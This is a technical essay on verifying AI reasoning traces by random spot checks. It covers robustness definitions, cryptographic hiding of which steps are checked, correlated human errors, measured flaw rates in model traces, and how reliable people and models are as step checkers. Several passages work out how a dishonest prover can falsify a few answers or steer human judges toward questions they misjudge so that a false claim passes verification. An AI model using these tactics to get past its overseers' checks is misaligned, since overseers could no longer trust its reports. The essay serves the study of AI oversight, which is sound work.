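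Suppose the conclusion rests on a chain of 1,000 judgments that must all hold. If the lawyer would reject just one of them, the prover has to falsify only that answer. Then 0.1% of the answers are false, and 20 random checks catch the false one 2% of the time. The claim that every clause in a contract is acceptable has the same weakness. Chen and colleagues' contract example requires every passage to be correct, so their protocol for robust computations doesn't cover it without further assumptions.

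A majority is robust only when the vote isn't close. If 499 clauses favor the client, two false answers are enough to change the result, and 20 checks catch them 4% of the time. A procedure that takes majorities therefore fails Chen and colleagues' definition if even one possible contract produces a near tie. Goldwasser and Kalai (2026), in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, apply the condition to each input separately. Under their definition, a computation is ε-robust on an input if the claim about that input is true, or if making the computation accept requires false answers to at least a share ε of the questions. The verifier doesn't have to know whether the condition holds, but the guarantee applies only when it does.

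The definition of ε-robustness also covers computations that start from a text supplied by the prover. One such computation reads a reasoning trace, asks a person whether each step follows, and accepts if every answer is yes. It is ε-robust on a false claim only if the person would reject at least a fraction ε of the steps in *every* possible trace for that claim. This property is error amplification with a person as the checker, and ordinary traces lack it.

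### Hiding which answers the verifier will check

Chen and colleagues' protocol requires the verifier to send fresh random choices after the prover has committed to its answers. Goldwasser and Kalai replace this exchange with a single short proof. During setup, before the prover writes anything, the verifier randomly picks about λ/ε places on the list, where λ is the security parameter, a number that sets how hard the system is to break. The public settings contain these places in a scrambled form that the prover can't read. Once the proof is finished, the verifier uses a secret key to extract the questions and answers at those places, then puts the questions to the oracle.

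The scrambling relies on learning with errors, a problem about noisy equations that cryptographers assume is very hard to solve. The chance of accepting a false robust claim is then negligible. For λ = 128, a common choice, and ε = 10%, the verifier asks about 1,280 questions. The contract has fewer clauses than that, so the guarantee saves human effort only if the computation is much longer or the verifier accepts a smaller λ.

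The prover can also update the proof as the computation continues, without keeping a full record of the earlier computation, which would suit an AI system that works on a task for days. However, the prover can certify an intermediate state only if that state is robust too. For example, a final majority may stay the same despite 100 false answers, even though a single false answer can change the running count halfway through.

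Goldwasser and Kalai also prove that the verifier sometimes needs the secret key. Suppose a verifier with no secret key and no random choices checks the claim that most of 1,000 answers are yes. Anyone who has the proof can work out which questions this verifier will ask. Suppose it asks 20, and an oracle answers yes to those and no to the other 980. A proof written as if all 1,000 answers were yes would still pass, even though the claim is false. The prover has to falsify at least 48% of the answers to reach a majority, so the failure isn't due to a lack of robustness.

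The full theorem applies when all of these conditions hold:

- The public settings are much shorter than the input, and whoever generates them doesn't consult the oracle.
- Both completeness and soundness hold even if the input is chosen after the settings become public.
- The verifier makes no random choices and asks far fewer questions than the computation does.

The length of the proof doesn't matter, but the settings have to be short because Goldwasser and Kalai prepare a separate input, with its own row of answers, for each possible version of them. They do this because the oracle must exist before anyone generates the settings. Although this oracle is artificial, the weakness matters in practice. If an auditor picks clauses by a fixed public rule, the prover can work out where it has to be honest.

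### Oracles with extra structure

A verifier can also get around the impossibility theorem, without needing a robust conclusion, if the oracle has a suitable structure. For example, the oracle's answers can be values of a low-degree polynomial that the verifier can query at any point of a finite field. Fortnow had found that a major algebraic theorem about interactive proofs holds again for oracles extended in this way, and *Algebrization*, by Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson, shows the same for the other known results that rely on such algebra.

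In Chen and colleagues' protocol for low-degree oracles, the verifier sends the oracle only one question. The prover finds a polynomial G whose values at 1, 2, 3 and so on are the computation's questions to the oracle. It also computes a polynomial F such that F(z) equals the oracle's value at G(z) for every point z. The prover commits to both polynomials and proves that the computation accepts when F supplies the answers. The verifier then picks a random point u, has the prover reveal G(u) and F(u), and checks F(u) against the oracle's value at G(u).

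By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, if even one answer is false, F and the true polynomial differ at nearly every point, much as one wrong gate causes errors almost everywhere in a PCP. With 1,000 questions and an oracle of degree 20, the two agree on at most about 20,000 points, in a field that may have 2^128 elements.

This could work for a database. A table with a million yes-or-no entries can be written as a polynomial of degree 20, and the owner could compute its value at any point by combining all million entries. A lawyer can't combine answers to every question anyone might ask. Chen and colleagues see the result as a first step toward oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn. Someone would have to show that human judgment has this kind of structure before the result could apply to it.

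The other possibility is a signed oracle, which attaches a digital signature to each question-and-answer pair. Anyone can check the signature, but only the holder of the signing key can produce it. Goldwasser and Kalai show that a prover can then give a short proof that it has a valid signature for every answer it used. The verifier doesn't need to query the oracle, and a chain of 1,000 judgments is no harder to verify than a majority vote.

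Signatures show who gave an answer, not whether it is right. In Chiesa and colleagues' version, a physician could sign judgments about an employee's fitness for work, and a laboratory could sign its test results. The verifier has to trust both to sign only genuine answers and keep their keys private. If the physician misreads a record and signs the result, the signature is still valid.

Someone also has to produce every signed answer. A lawyer who signs a judgment on each of the 1,000 clauses has already read the contract, so the signatures save no human attention. Signatures are more useful when the answers already exist, as in a database, or are easy to produce, as with an approved model running on hardware that signs its results. Signatures can also protect privacy. To spot-check whether a drug candidate binds to its target, a verifier has to submit the molecule, which may be a trade secret.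 Chiesa and colleagues prove that without signatures, no general method can keep such data hidden, even if verification is allowed to take much longer than the original computation.

### Whether redundancy makes an argument robust

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement for human judgment. People make mistakes, so a conclusion that would change if a few of their answers did isn't very meaningful. They suggest that many tasks could become robust through redundancy, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. They leave open how to make this precise and which realistic tasks would qualify.

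Having several people judge the same step works well when their mistakes are independent. Suppose a lawyer has a 1% chance of misjudging each clause in a contract. Over 1,000 clauses, the lawyer will almost certainly make at least one mistake. If five lawyers judge every clause and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong on about one clause in 100,000, so the chance that it is wrong anywhere in the contract is about 1%.

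Having five lawyers vote on each clause does much less against a prover who chooses where to lie. Suppose all five would reject clause 612. The list now has 5,000 answers, and the prover has to falsify three of them to win the vote on that clause. This is 0.06% of the list, compared with 0.1% when one lawyer judged each clause, so cheating is harder to detect. Twenty random checks catch the prover only 1.2% of the time. With more lawyers per clause, the share of false answers falls toward 0.05%. The verifier can get back to 0.1% by asking all five lawyers about each sampled clause, but that takes five times as many questions.

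Redundancy raises ε when it gives the conclusion several separate lines of support. Suppose 1,000 judgments form lines of argument of equal length, and the conclusion holds if most of the lines do. Suppose also that the conclusion is false and that each line contains exactly one step that a person would reject. To make the conclusion appear to hold, a prover has to falsify one answer in each of just over half the lines.

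| Arrangement of 1,000 judgments | Answers to falsify | False share of the list | Chance that 20 checks catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line of 1,000 steps | 1 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 10 lines of 100 steps | 6 | 0.6% | 11% |
| 100 lines of 10 steps | 51 | 5.1% | 65% |
| 1,000 lines of one step | 501 | 50.1% | over 99.999% |

With many lines of argument of L steps each, ε is about 1/(2L). The length of each line matters much more than the total number of judgments, so adding a second or third long derivation helps little. Many questions also don't have 100 short, separate arguments for the same answer. For example, a mathematician usually has one proof of a lemma.

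The table also assumes that the lines fail independently. If all 100 lines rely on one definition that a person judged once, the prover may only have to falsify that judgment. According to UK AISI's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory*, most practical computations probably have at least one such weak point. For example, a model may first interpret a vague question and then gather many pieces of evidence. If it misinterprets the question, all of the evidence may be irrelevant.

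Threshold theorems for other kinds of computation show how to make a fragile computation stable, much as error correction does. UK AISI lists a similar theorem for arguments in natural language as an open problem. It also warns that a model could supply many pieces of evidence that look independent but come from one source. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes the same difficulty for an overall safety assessment that draws on four research results. If the results are uncertain for related reasons, a reader can't easily tell how much confidence to place in them together.

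### When people make the same mistake

All of these theorems treat the oracle's answer as correct. If the oracle is a lawyer, a prover cheats by misreporting what the lawyer said, and a spot check exposes this by asking the lawyer again. If the lawyer is wrong, the prover's list and the spot check contain the same mistake.

Suppose 1,000 judgments decide a question by majority. The right answer is no in 700 cases, but a common misconception leads people to answer yes in 600. The majority's conclusion is therefore false, even though the prover reports every answer faithfully and all the checks pass. The conclusion is also robust, since an adversary would have to change 100 answers to undo the majority.

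More judges would help if they didn't share the same misconception. UK AISI's agenda describes human biases as highly correlated, both over time and between judges. Asking the same person again next week or rephrasing the question may therefore produce the same error. Rephrasing helps when the wording caused the mistake, but not when the person lacks a fact or holds a false belief.

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) calculates how correlated errors affect a majority vote among three AI judges that are each wrong 15% of the time. If their errors were independent, the vote would be wrong about 6% of the time. With an assumed correlation of 0.6 between the errors of any two judges, it is wrong 11.4% of the time. This result matches a simple model in which the judges act as one judge 60% of the time and independently otherwise. In that model,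 adding more judges could never bring the error below 9%. The 0.6 correlation is a deliberately cautious assumption about models from one family, not a measurement of people.

The survey *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) reports that layers of checking that fail for the same reasons give little more protection than one layer. Mixing people with models, or models from several companies, may reduce the overlap in errors, but the survey also reports that models from different providers make correlated errors. Human reference answers can be unreliable too. In BIRD Mini-Dev, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries, experts found annotation errors in 52.8% of the examples, and correcting the labels in such benchmarks changed the ranking of AI agents. A spot check against the original labels would have penalized some correct answers and passed some wrong ones.

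A prover that writes its own argument can make human error a bigger problem, because it chooses which questions people judge. If people misjudge only 1% of a million possible questions, they are wrong on 10,000 of them, which is enough to fill a 1,000-step argument entirely with steps they misjudge. Training that rewards the prover for convincing people could push it toward such questions, even without any intent to mislead. People's error rate on ordinary questions therefore doesn't limit how often they will be wrong about the steps a prover chooses.

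## Where the flaws lie in traces that models write today

In long traces by one small current model, about one step in 100 would fail a spot check, so 10 random checks find no flaw about 90% of the time. Other traces reach a wrong answer even though every step would pass, so random step checks can't expose them, however many steps the verifier reads.

### How many steps fail

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, studied 11,718 traces by Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on three kinds of problem: working out from clues who lives in which house, combining four numbers to make 24 (the 24 Game), and planning, such as finding the moves that rearrange a stack of blocks. Another language model translated each step into a standard form, and an ordinary program then worked out which earlier results the step depended on. Because these problems have exact rules, the program could also test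 whether each new result followed. When a result doesn't follow, Li and colleagues call it an "infeasible derivation", which is essentially a flaw.

The house puzzles had 1.12 infeasible derivations per 100 steps, the planning problems 0.89 and the 24 Game 0.85. If 1% of steps would fail a check, 10 random checks catch a flaw 10% of the time and 50 checks 39% of the time. These rates are averages over all traces, but only 60% of the house-puzzle traces contained an infeasible derivation. Counting only those traces would raise the house-puzzle rate to at most about 1.9 per 100 steps, unless flawed traces are shorter than clean ones. At that rate, 50 checks catch a flaw 62% of the time.

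The verifier would gain little by focusing on the end of the trace, since the last third contains 38% of the infeasible derivations. Using a larger model may not lower the rate much either. The rate fell between the 1.7-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, but not between the 8-billion and 32-billion versions. Some of the counted flaws are false alarms. Four researchers reviewed a sample and agreed with the program on 27 of 34.

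Short answers look very different. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) asked three small and mid-sized models 866 questions that require combining facts from several passages. Two people labeled each of the 2,598 responses step by step, and a third settled their disagreements. They found 936 unsound steps across 539 responses, or 1.7 per flawed response. The average response had fewer than five substantive steps, so more than a third of the steps in a flawed response of that length would be unsound. Ten random checks of such a response would almost always find an unsound step, but reading every step would be less work.

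Between these extremes are 13 traces from DeltaBench, a collection of long model traces with known errors. For *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026), annotators reviewed 1,171 sentences from these traces that make a checkable claim. The published accuracy figures for an automatic checker imply that 10 of 150 such sentences were wrong in one trace and 7 of 154 in another. The annotators also counted factual mistakes and errors that the model later corrected, so fewer sentences may be flawed in the narrower sense of not following from what they cite.

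All of these traces come from models well behind the strongest ones of 2026. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses models closer to the strongest. Mathematicians with PhD-level training analyzed its 888 model-written proofs from start to finish. In each invalid proof, they marked the recoverable errors, such as slips in notation, and the first fatal error. They did not have to mark later fatal errors, so their labels don't give the total number of flawed steps. If a 100-step proof has one fatal error and no other flaws, 10 random checks have a 10% chance of finding it. *AdvancedMathBench* reports that model-written proofs often contain minor slips before the fatal error. A random check may therefore flag a slip that is easy to repair, and the verifier may never see the fatal error.

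The table gives detection rates for a verifier who never misjudges a step.

| Trace | Share of steps that would fail | 10 checks | 50 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-step answer with typical unsound steps (Chu and colleagues) | 37% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 150 checkable sentences, 10 of them wrong (*When the Chain Breaks*) | 6.7% | 50% | 97% |
| 154 checkable sentences, 7 of them wrong (*When the Chain Breaks*) | 4.5% | 37% | 90% |
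| Long puzzle trace (Li and colleagues) | about 1% | 10% | 39% |
| Hypothetical 1,000-step argument with one flaw | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| Wrong answer after steps that are all sound | 0% | 0% | 0% |

### Isolated flaws and bursts

In one 97-step trace in *When the Chain Breaks*, the model wrote that it had to borrow one from the thousands but didn't reduce the thousands digit. The final answer depended on this mistake. A random check has a 1 in 97 chance of landing on that step, so 10 checks would find it about 10% of the time. The mistake later led to impossible values, such as a digit equal to 10, and the model went back several times to adjust other digits. A reader who checked one of those passages would have a clue that something was wrong, though other flaws might not leave any.

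Flaws can also come in bursts, with many bad steps close together. If the verifier draws each check independently, the chance of finding a flaw depends only on the number of bad steps, not on where they are. If a 1,000-step trace contains 20 bad steps, 50 checks find at least one of them 64% of the time. But a verifier may prefer to read those 50 steps as 10 passages of five adjacent steps, because adjacent steps share context. If the 20 bad steps form a single burst, the chance of hitting it then drops to about 22%.

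A long run of flagged steps can come from a single false alarm. The checker in *When the Chain Breaks* first uses a language model to identify which earlier statements each step relies on. It then looks up factual claims on the web and translates the logic into a form that a program called Z3 can test. In the trace with 10 wrong sentences, it flagged one run of 18 sentences and another of 98. The run of 18 began when the checker marked a statement about sums of consecutive integers as false because its web search had found a similar but different claim. It then flagged the later steps that depended on that statement. Across all 13 traces, 44% of the false alarms were inherited in this way.

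A checker like this seems to amplify errors, since one bad step makes many later steps fail. But it also amplifies its own mistakes. At least one of ten random checks would almost certainly land in the run of 98, which covers two thirds of that trace's checkable sentences. The checks are also no longer local, because the verifier has to trace each step back to everything it depends on.

The gain might be small even with a perfect checker. Li and colleagues found that a median of 2.6% of a trace's text was built on an infeasible derivation. If a trace had one such flaw and every step built on it also failed, 10 checks would catch it about 23% of the time and 50 checks about 73%.

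### Wrong answers without a failing step

Chu and colleagues give an example in which Qwen3-8B must say which film, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*, has the director who was born first. Every step of its reasoning is sound. It finds both directors and their birth years and concludes that the director of *Moonstruck* was born first, but it then gives the wrong answer, *Please Give*.

Chu and colleagues call a trace locally sound if the evidence and the earlier steps support every step. It is globally sufficient if it also pursues what the question asked and establishes the answer the model gives. In 145 of the 2,598 responses, the trace was locally sound but not globally sufficient:

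- In 69, the trace established the right answer but the model gave a different one.
- In 51, the trace pursued something other than what the question asked.
- In 25, the trace stopped before it had established the right answer.

These responses include 132 of the 484 wrong answers, so a perfect verifier who read every step but never compared the steps with the question or the answer would still accept 27% of the wrong answers. When a trace leaves something out, there is no bad step for a random check to find.

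A wrong plan can be just as hard to see. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, tested LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023, on grade-school math problems. It got 72% of the test questions wrong on the first attempt, yet 67.1% of its failures contained no false equation. In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The model multiplied 16 by 3 to get 48, subtracted 3 and then 4, and multiplied the result by 2 to get $82. The equations are all true, but the right answer is $18.

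The strongest models rarely fail on problems this easy, but they can still choose a wrong plan. Kong and colleagues sorted two models' failed proofs by type of error. For GPT-5.5, the best prover they tested, 43.6% of 94 failures were strategy errors, in which the model misread the problem or set out to prove the wrong thing. Another 27.7% were reasoning errors, such as unjustified leaps and false claims. For the much weaker Intern-S2-Preview-35B, only 27.1% of 177 failures were strategy errors and 45.8% were reasoning errors. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but if models improve mostly by making fewer bad steps, a growing share of their remaining failures will be strategy errors, which step checks tend to miss.

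ARBOR contains similar cases. About a quarter of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers didn't depend on any infeasible derivation. In some, the plan stopped before reaching the goal, and in others the model misread a clue or the starting position.

### Checks that connect the steps to the question

Whether a wrong plan passes a spot check depends on what the verifier sees. Suppose a problem gives 16 eggs laid and 3 eaten, and a model wrongly multiplies the two. A verifier who sees only "16 × 3 = 48" will accept it because the arithmetic is correct. If the step also had to state what the 48 counts and which sentence of the problem it relies on, the verifier could see that nothing in the problem calls for multiplying these numbers.

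Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, tested reasoning traces on artificial word problems for which a program can check whether each step uses the right quantities. On the hardest problems, 750 right answers came with invalid traces. Of these traces, 384 passed every check that looked only at the trace but failed when the program compared them with the problem, in 377 cases because a step used the wrong quantities. The program found these errors one step at a time, so random checks could find them too, as long as each check includes the relevant part of the problem.

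Omissions require a different kind of check. Chu and colleagues tested two that do not examine the evidence. The alignment check tests whether the trace addresses the question, and the closure check tests whether it establishes the answer. With thresholds that flagged at most 5% of reliable traces, the automated alignment check caught 67% of the locally sound traces that addressed the wrong question. The closure check caught 57% of the locally sound traces in which the model's answer differed from the one it had established. Three existing methods that compare claims with the evidence caught at most 11% of all locally sound but insufficient traces.

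Both checks require reading the whole trace, which is easy with five steps but defeats the purpose of sampling with 1,000. In a long trace, the prover could end with a short summary that states the conclusion and the few results that directly support it. The verifier would always compare this summary with the question and the answer, which would catch the *Please Give* mistake however long the trace was. To find an omission deeper in the argument, the verifier would also have to check whether the steps listed under each intermediate result are enough to prove it. Those checks could be random, but a single missing case would usually make only one of them fail.

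Hegde also tested plans by changing one number in the question. A program repeats the trace's calculation with the new number, and the model answers the changed question from scratch. When the price of the eggs was changed from $2 to $5, the calculation gave $205, but the model answered $450. The mismatch counts against the trace, even though both answers are wrong. Where the test was possible, it rejected 81.4% of the traces with a wrong plan or a misread question, but also 45.5% of the correct traces, so it is too unreliable to use as a spot check on its own.

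### Right answers after invalid steps

A trace can also contain invalid steps and still end in the right answer. Puduppully and colleagues trained a small model from scratch, using only valid traces, on problems of up to 15 operations. They tested it on 4,096 new problems at each level of difficulty. The share of its right answers that came with an invalid trace rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23.

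Some of these answers may be right by coincidence. If two quantities both equal 21, a step that uses the wrong one still gives the right number. Such coincidences are more likely than usual here because all values are remainders after division by 23. An answer of zero is right about 15% of the time. The model has only 124 million parameters, so the percentages are weak evidence about frontier models. But the experiment shows that right answers with invalid traces can become much more common when problems are harder than those in training, even if every training example was valid.

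For the more natural questions that Chu and colleagues used, roughly a third of the responses with an unsound step still had the right answer. Completeness covers only true claims with honest proofs, so rejecting these responses doesn't violate it, but the user still loses a right answer.

In long traces, many flaws do not affect the final answer. On the planning problems in ARBOR, 96% of traces contained an infeasible derivation and 26% ended in a valid plan, so at least four in five of the traces with valid plans contained an infeasible derivation. Across the three kinds of problem, only 6% to 14% of infeasible derivations were on the chain of steps that the final answer depended on. Most of the others were in attempts that the final answer did not use. A verifier who samples from the whole trace and rejects it at the first failed check would reject many right answers because of mistakes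 that did not affect them.

Sampling only the chain of steps that the answer depends on separates good traces from bad ones better than sampling the full trace. In the 24 Game, this chain contained an infeasible derivation for 65% of wrong answers and 1% of right ones. The figures were 79% and 13% for planning, but only 35% and 15% for the house puzzles. The chain is also much shorter than the full trace. In planning traces with wrong answers, 93% of the text lay outside it. This method requires traces that state which earlier steps each step relies on. Li and colleagues had to reconstruct these links with a language model and a separate program for each kind of problem.

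## How reliably people and models can check one step

The detection rates so far assume a checker who never misjudges a step. Real checkers miss some flaws and object to some sound steps. False alarms usually do more harm than misses, because most sampled steps are good even when the trace is flawed, and a sound trace has to pass every check.

### Misses and false alarms

Let s be the share of bad steps that a checker catches and f the share of good steps that it wrongly flags. As before, ε is the share of possible checks that ought to fail. A random check lands on a bad step and catches it with probability εs, so the chance that q independent checks catch at least one real flaw is

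1 − (1 − εs)^q.

A sound trace passes all q checks with probability

(1 − f)^q.

Suppose 10% of the steps in a flawed trace are wrong (ε), and a verifier checks 20 steps at random. It recognizes 75% of the wrong steps it checks (s) and mistakenly flags 5% of the sound ones (f). It then has a 79% chance of catching a real flaw in a flawed trace, compared with 88% for a perfect checker. If a single flagged step is enough to reject a trace, false alarms raise the rejection rate for flawed traces to 92%, but the verifier also rejects 64% of sound traces, so a rejection is weak evidence that anything is wrong.

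Making more checks catches more flawed traces but also rejects more sound ones. Suppose the verifier wants to catch 95% of flawed traces and pass 90% of sound ones. If 10% of the steps in a flawed trace are flawed (ε) and a check catches a flawed step 75% of the time (s), the verifier needs 39 checks, and the false-alarm rate per check (f) must be below 0.27%. If the format raised ε to 50%, seven checks would be enough, and f could be as high as 1.5%. Amplification therefore also reduces the number of sound traces rejected, because fewer checks leave fewer chances for a false alarm.

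Checking every step of an ordinary 1,000-step trace with one flaw doesn't solve the problem, because a verifier that wrongly flags 5% of sound steps (f = 5%) would raise about 50 false alarms and at most one correct one.

### How well experts judge a sentence

For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had experts review, sentence by sentence, arguments by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about law, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. To measure how well people do at this task, the researchers compared expert judgments on 20 arguments per dataset with the reviewers' shared verdicts. In law, one expert caught 82% of the flawed sentences and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. A Lojban expert caught 87% and wrongly flagged 1%. On the surgical arguments, a majority vote of three clinicians caught 90% and wrongly flagged 9%.

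These rates are probably close to the best people can do. The comparison leaves out the 890 of 4,843 sentences (18%) on which the original reviewers disagreed. The experts also worked with whole arguments, whereas a spot check may show only one step and what it cites.

An expert can also flag the right sentence for the wrong reason. The legal expert caught 82% of the flawed sentences but described the same error as the reference for only 59%. Programmers did worse on explanations that reached the right verdict about a piece of code through faulty reasoning, naming the reference error in 26% of cases, although part of this gap may come from ambiguity about what the error was. Recchia and colleagues suggest that flaws are easier to find when the conclusion is wrong. A person who sees only a step from the middle of a trace can't use the conclusion as a clue.

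An experiment by the research nonprofit Ought (2020) was closer to a spot check, because each judge saw only one step. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, supported by subclaims and short quotes. A second expert added quotes against it. Each judge then estimated how likely one claim was to be true, given the support for it. At least four people judged each step, and an argument counted as valid only if all its steps did.

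The experiment covered 49 arguments with about four steps each. The best rule accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. It accepted a claim only if roughly the most skeptical judgment of each step was above 23%. Ought chose this rule after seeing the results, and performance depended heavily on the choice. A more ordinary rule, which required the 25th-percentile judgment to exceed 50%, accepted 12 of the true claims and 9 of the false ones. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

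In eight of those nine wrongly accepted arguments, judges did not notice that some evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's *political statement* had spread worldwide. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading. None of them established that the reviewer was glad because of the politics, and the reviewer was in fact pleased about the film's artistic treatment of history.

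Other steps were impossible to judge without more context. One false claim was that a film's characters were high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats". The reviewer also mentioned that one of them is a college graduate, but the judge never saw that passage. A more careful judge won't help if a step's meaning depends on text outside the check.

### Labels for individual steps

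Process supervision trains or scores a model on its individual steps, not only on its final answer. The usual tool is a process reward model, which takes a problem and a solution and scores each step.

In 2022 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues made the first comprehensive comparison of feedback on steps and feedback on answers for a natural-language task, using math word problems. According to Recchia and colleagues, the results suggested that feedback on steps might catch errors that feedback on answers misses. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues reported in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that their model supervised on steps solved 78% of a set of competition problems, considerably more than the version supervised on answers. They also released PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 human judgments of single steps.

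Human labels are expensive, so later projects such as Math-Shepherd (2023) estimated them by having a model finish the solution several times from a given step. If eight of ten continuations reach the known right answer, the step scores 0.8. This score measures how often the step leads to the right answer, not whether it follows from the earlier steps. A mistake that the model usually corrects later gets a high score, and a valid first step on a very hard problem gets a low one. The method also needs a final answer to compare with, which a proof doesn't have.

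*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) gets labels from Lean instead. A model writes each step of a proof in prose with a matching line of Lean, without seeing whether Lean accepts it. Steps before the first failing line count as correct, and that line's step and all later ones count as incorrect. A second model separates mathematical errors from mistakes in Lean syntax. This produced 152,005 labeled steps in 10,634 proofs without human annotation.

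Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to check proofs in ordinary language. The share of 200 held-out proofs in which it labeled every step correctly rose from 48% to 75%. Equal training on PRM800K brought the same model to only 60%. On ProcessBench, an older benchmark with mostly shorter solutions, the PRM800K version scored higher, 83 against 75. The researchers think this is mainly because the labels follow different conventions. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity, while their own labels mark the first unjustified step. A checker's s and f therefore depend partly on what the labelers count as a bad step.

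### How well current models judge a step

On the same 200 proofs, four commercial models labeled every step correctly in 71.7% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 80.3% (Claude Opus 5) of cases, with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 in between. In one run of each model, all four mislabeled the same 26 proofs. If their mistakes were independent, the expected number of proofs mislabeled by all four would be less than one.

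Some of these shared mistakes may be errors in the labels. Before finalizing their data, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review steps that their method had marked as mathematical errors. In each of the two most common categories, it judged 13 of 30 steps sound. Where the labels are right, though, the models are making the same mistakes, so asking a second model to confirm the first one's judgment would not help.

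Figures for single steps are more useful for estimating s and f. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematical experts graded 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent olympiad-level problems. *Hard2Verify* then tested 29 checkers and reports the arithmetic and harmonic means of each checker's accuracy on good steps and its accuracy on bad steps, which determine both rates. GPT-5, the best checker, caught about 79% of the bad steps and wrongly flagged 6% of the good ones, which is close to the worked example above.

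The next table applies such rates to 20 random checks in a format with ε = 10%. The expert rates come from Recchia and colleagues and the model rates from Pandit and colleagues. The experts and models judged different material, so the table does not show which are better at checking.

| Checker | Bad steps caught (s) | Good steps flagged (f) | Flaw caught in 20 checks | Sound trace passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
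| Legal expert | 82% | 3.6% | 82% | 48% |
| Lojban expert | 87% | 1.2% | 84% | 79% |
| Three clinicians, by majority | 90% | 8.5% | 85% | 17% |
| GPT-5 | 79% | 5.7% | 81% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 2.5% | 59% | 60% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 1.6% | 18% | 73% |

None of these checkers comes near the 0.27% false-alarm rate needed to pass 90% of sound traces while catching 95% of flawed ones. The weaker models raise few false alarms mainly because they accept almost everything. An easy benchmark can hide this weakness. The process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78 on ProcessBench at finding the first error in a solution but 37 on Hard2Verify, where the researchers estimate that random guessing would score 50.

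The figures for Hard2Verify probably make spot checks look too easy. Its graders marked a step as incorrect if it built on an earlier mistake, even if it followed logically, so 42% of all steps counted as incorrect. A checker that notices one error can then reject the steps after it too. GPT-5 rejected about 94% of the flawed solutions but correctly identified the first error, which is the one a spot check has to catch, in only 68% of them.

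Newer models are not clearly better at checking solutions. The four commercial models that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues ran on Hard2Verify had a balanced accuracy of 81% to 86% on whole solutions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of sound solutions a model accepts and the share of flawed ones it rejects. GPT-5 had scored 90% a year earlier, though with different instructions.

### Asking again

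Judging each sampled step three times and taking the majority verdict can reduce both kinds of error. If the mistakes were independent, s would rise from 75% to 84% and f would fall from 5% to 0.7%. With 20 sampled steps and ε = 10%, a sound trace would then pass 86% of the time instead of 36%, and the verifier would catch a real flaw 83% of the time.

A model asked the same question again tends to repeat its mistakes. Pandit and colleagues took majority votes over as many as 16 quick judgments by gpt-oss-20B, a small open-weight model, and found almost no improvement over a single judgment. Longer reasoning raised the harmonic mean of the model's accuracies on good and bad steps from 60 to 71.

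Varying the instructions across repeated checks can make a model's mistakes less alike. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested six models on whole proofs of olympiad-level problems. With ordinary prompts, average balanced accuracy ranged from 77% for Qwen3.5-35B to 88% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They then combined 12 calls to a single model into a panel. Five calls used a general grading prompt, and the other seven each used a prompt for a specific check, such as how the proof applied known theorems. The panel accepted a proof if at least eight calls did. On one set of proofs, it raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% and reduced both missed flaws and false alarms.

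One mistake that Naik and colleagues describe is especially relevant to spot checks. A model sometimes notices a gap in a proof, invents the missing argument, and accepts the proof as if the argument had been there. A strong checker may do this more easily than a weak one. Naik and colleagues found a prompt that uses this habit by asking the model to repair the proof and to reject it if the repair is more than trivial.

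A prompt that demanded a rigorous step-by-step evaluation made models reject many correct proofs. Naik and colleagues suspect that a model checking one step at a time can miss how the proof's overall structure resolves an apparent problem. A verifier who sees only isolated steps would have the same difficulty.

### Tolerating some flags

The verifier could also wait for several flags before rejecting a trace. In the worked example, each check raises a flag 5% of the time on a sound trace and 12% of the time on a flawed one. More checks make these two rates easier to tell apart.

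| Rule | Sound traces accepted | Flawed traces rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 20 checks, reject at the first flag | 36% | 92% |
| 20 checks, reject at two flags | 74% | 71% |
| 100 checks, reject at nine flags | 94% | 86% |

About 160 checks would bring both error rates to around 5%. That number depends heavily on amplification. The difference in flag rates is ε(s − f), so the number of checks needed grows roughly with 1/ε², whereas with a perfect checker it grows only with 1/ε. If ε were 0.1% instead of 10%, the verifier would need about a million independent judgments, which a 1,000-step trace can't provide.

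A threshold also requires the verifier to know f, the checker's false-alarm rate. Suppose a sound proof uses unfamiliar notation that raises f from 5% to 12%. The proof then draws as many flags as a flawed trace would.

Appeals avoid this problem by sending each flagged step to a second, more careful reader. If this reader upholds 95% of the real detections and 5% of the false alarms, a sound trace passes 20 checks 95% of the time, and the verifier still catches a real flaw 77% of the time. The second reader sees only one step per sound trace on average, so appeals can take much less work than judging every sampled step three times.

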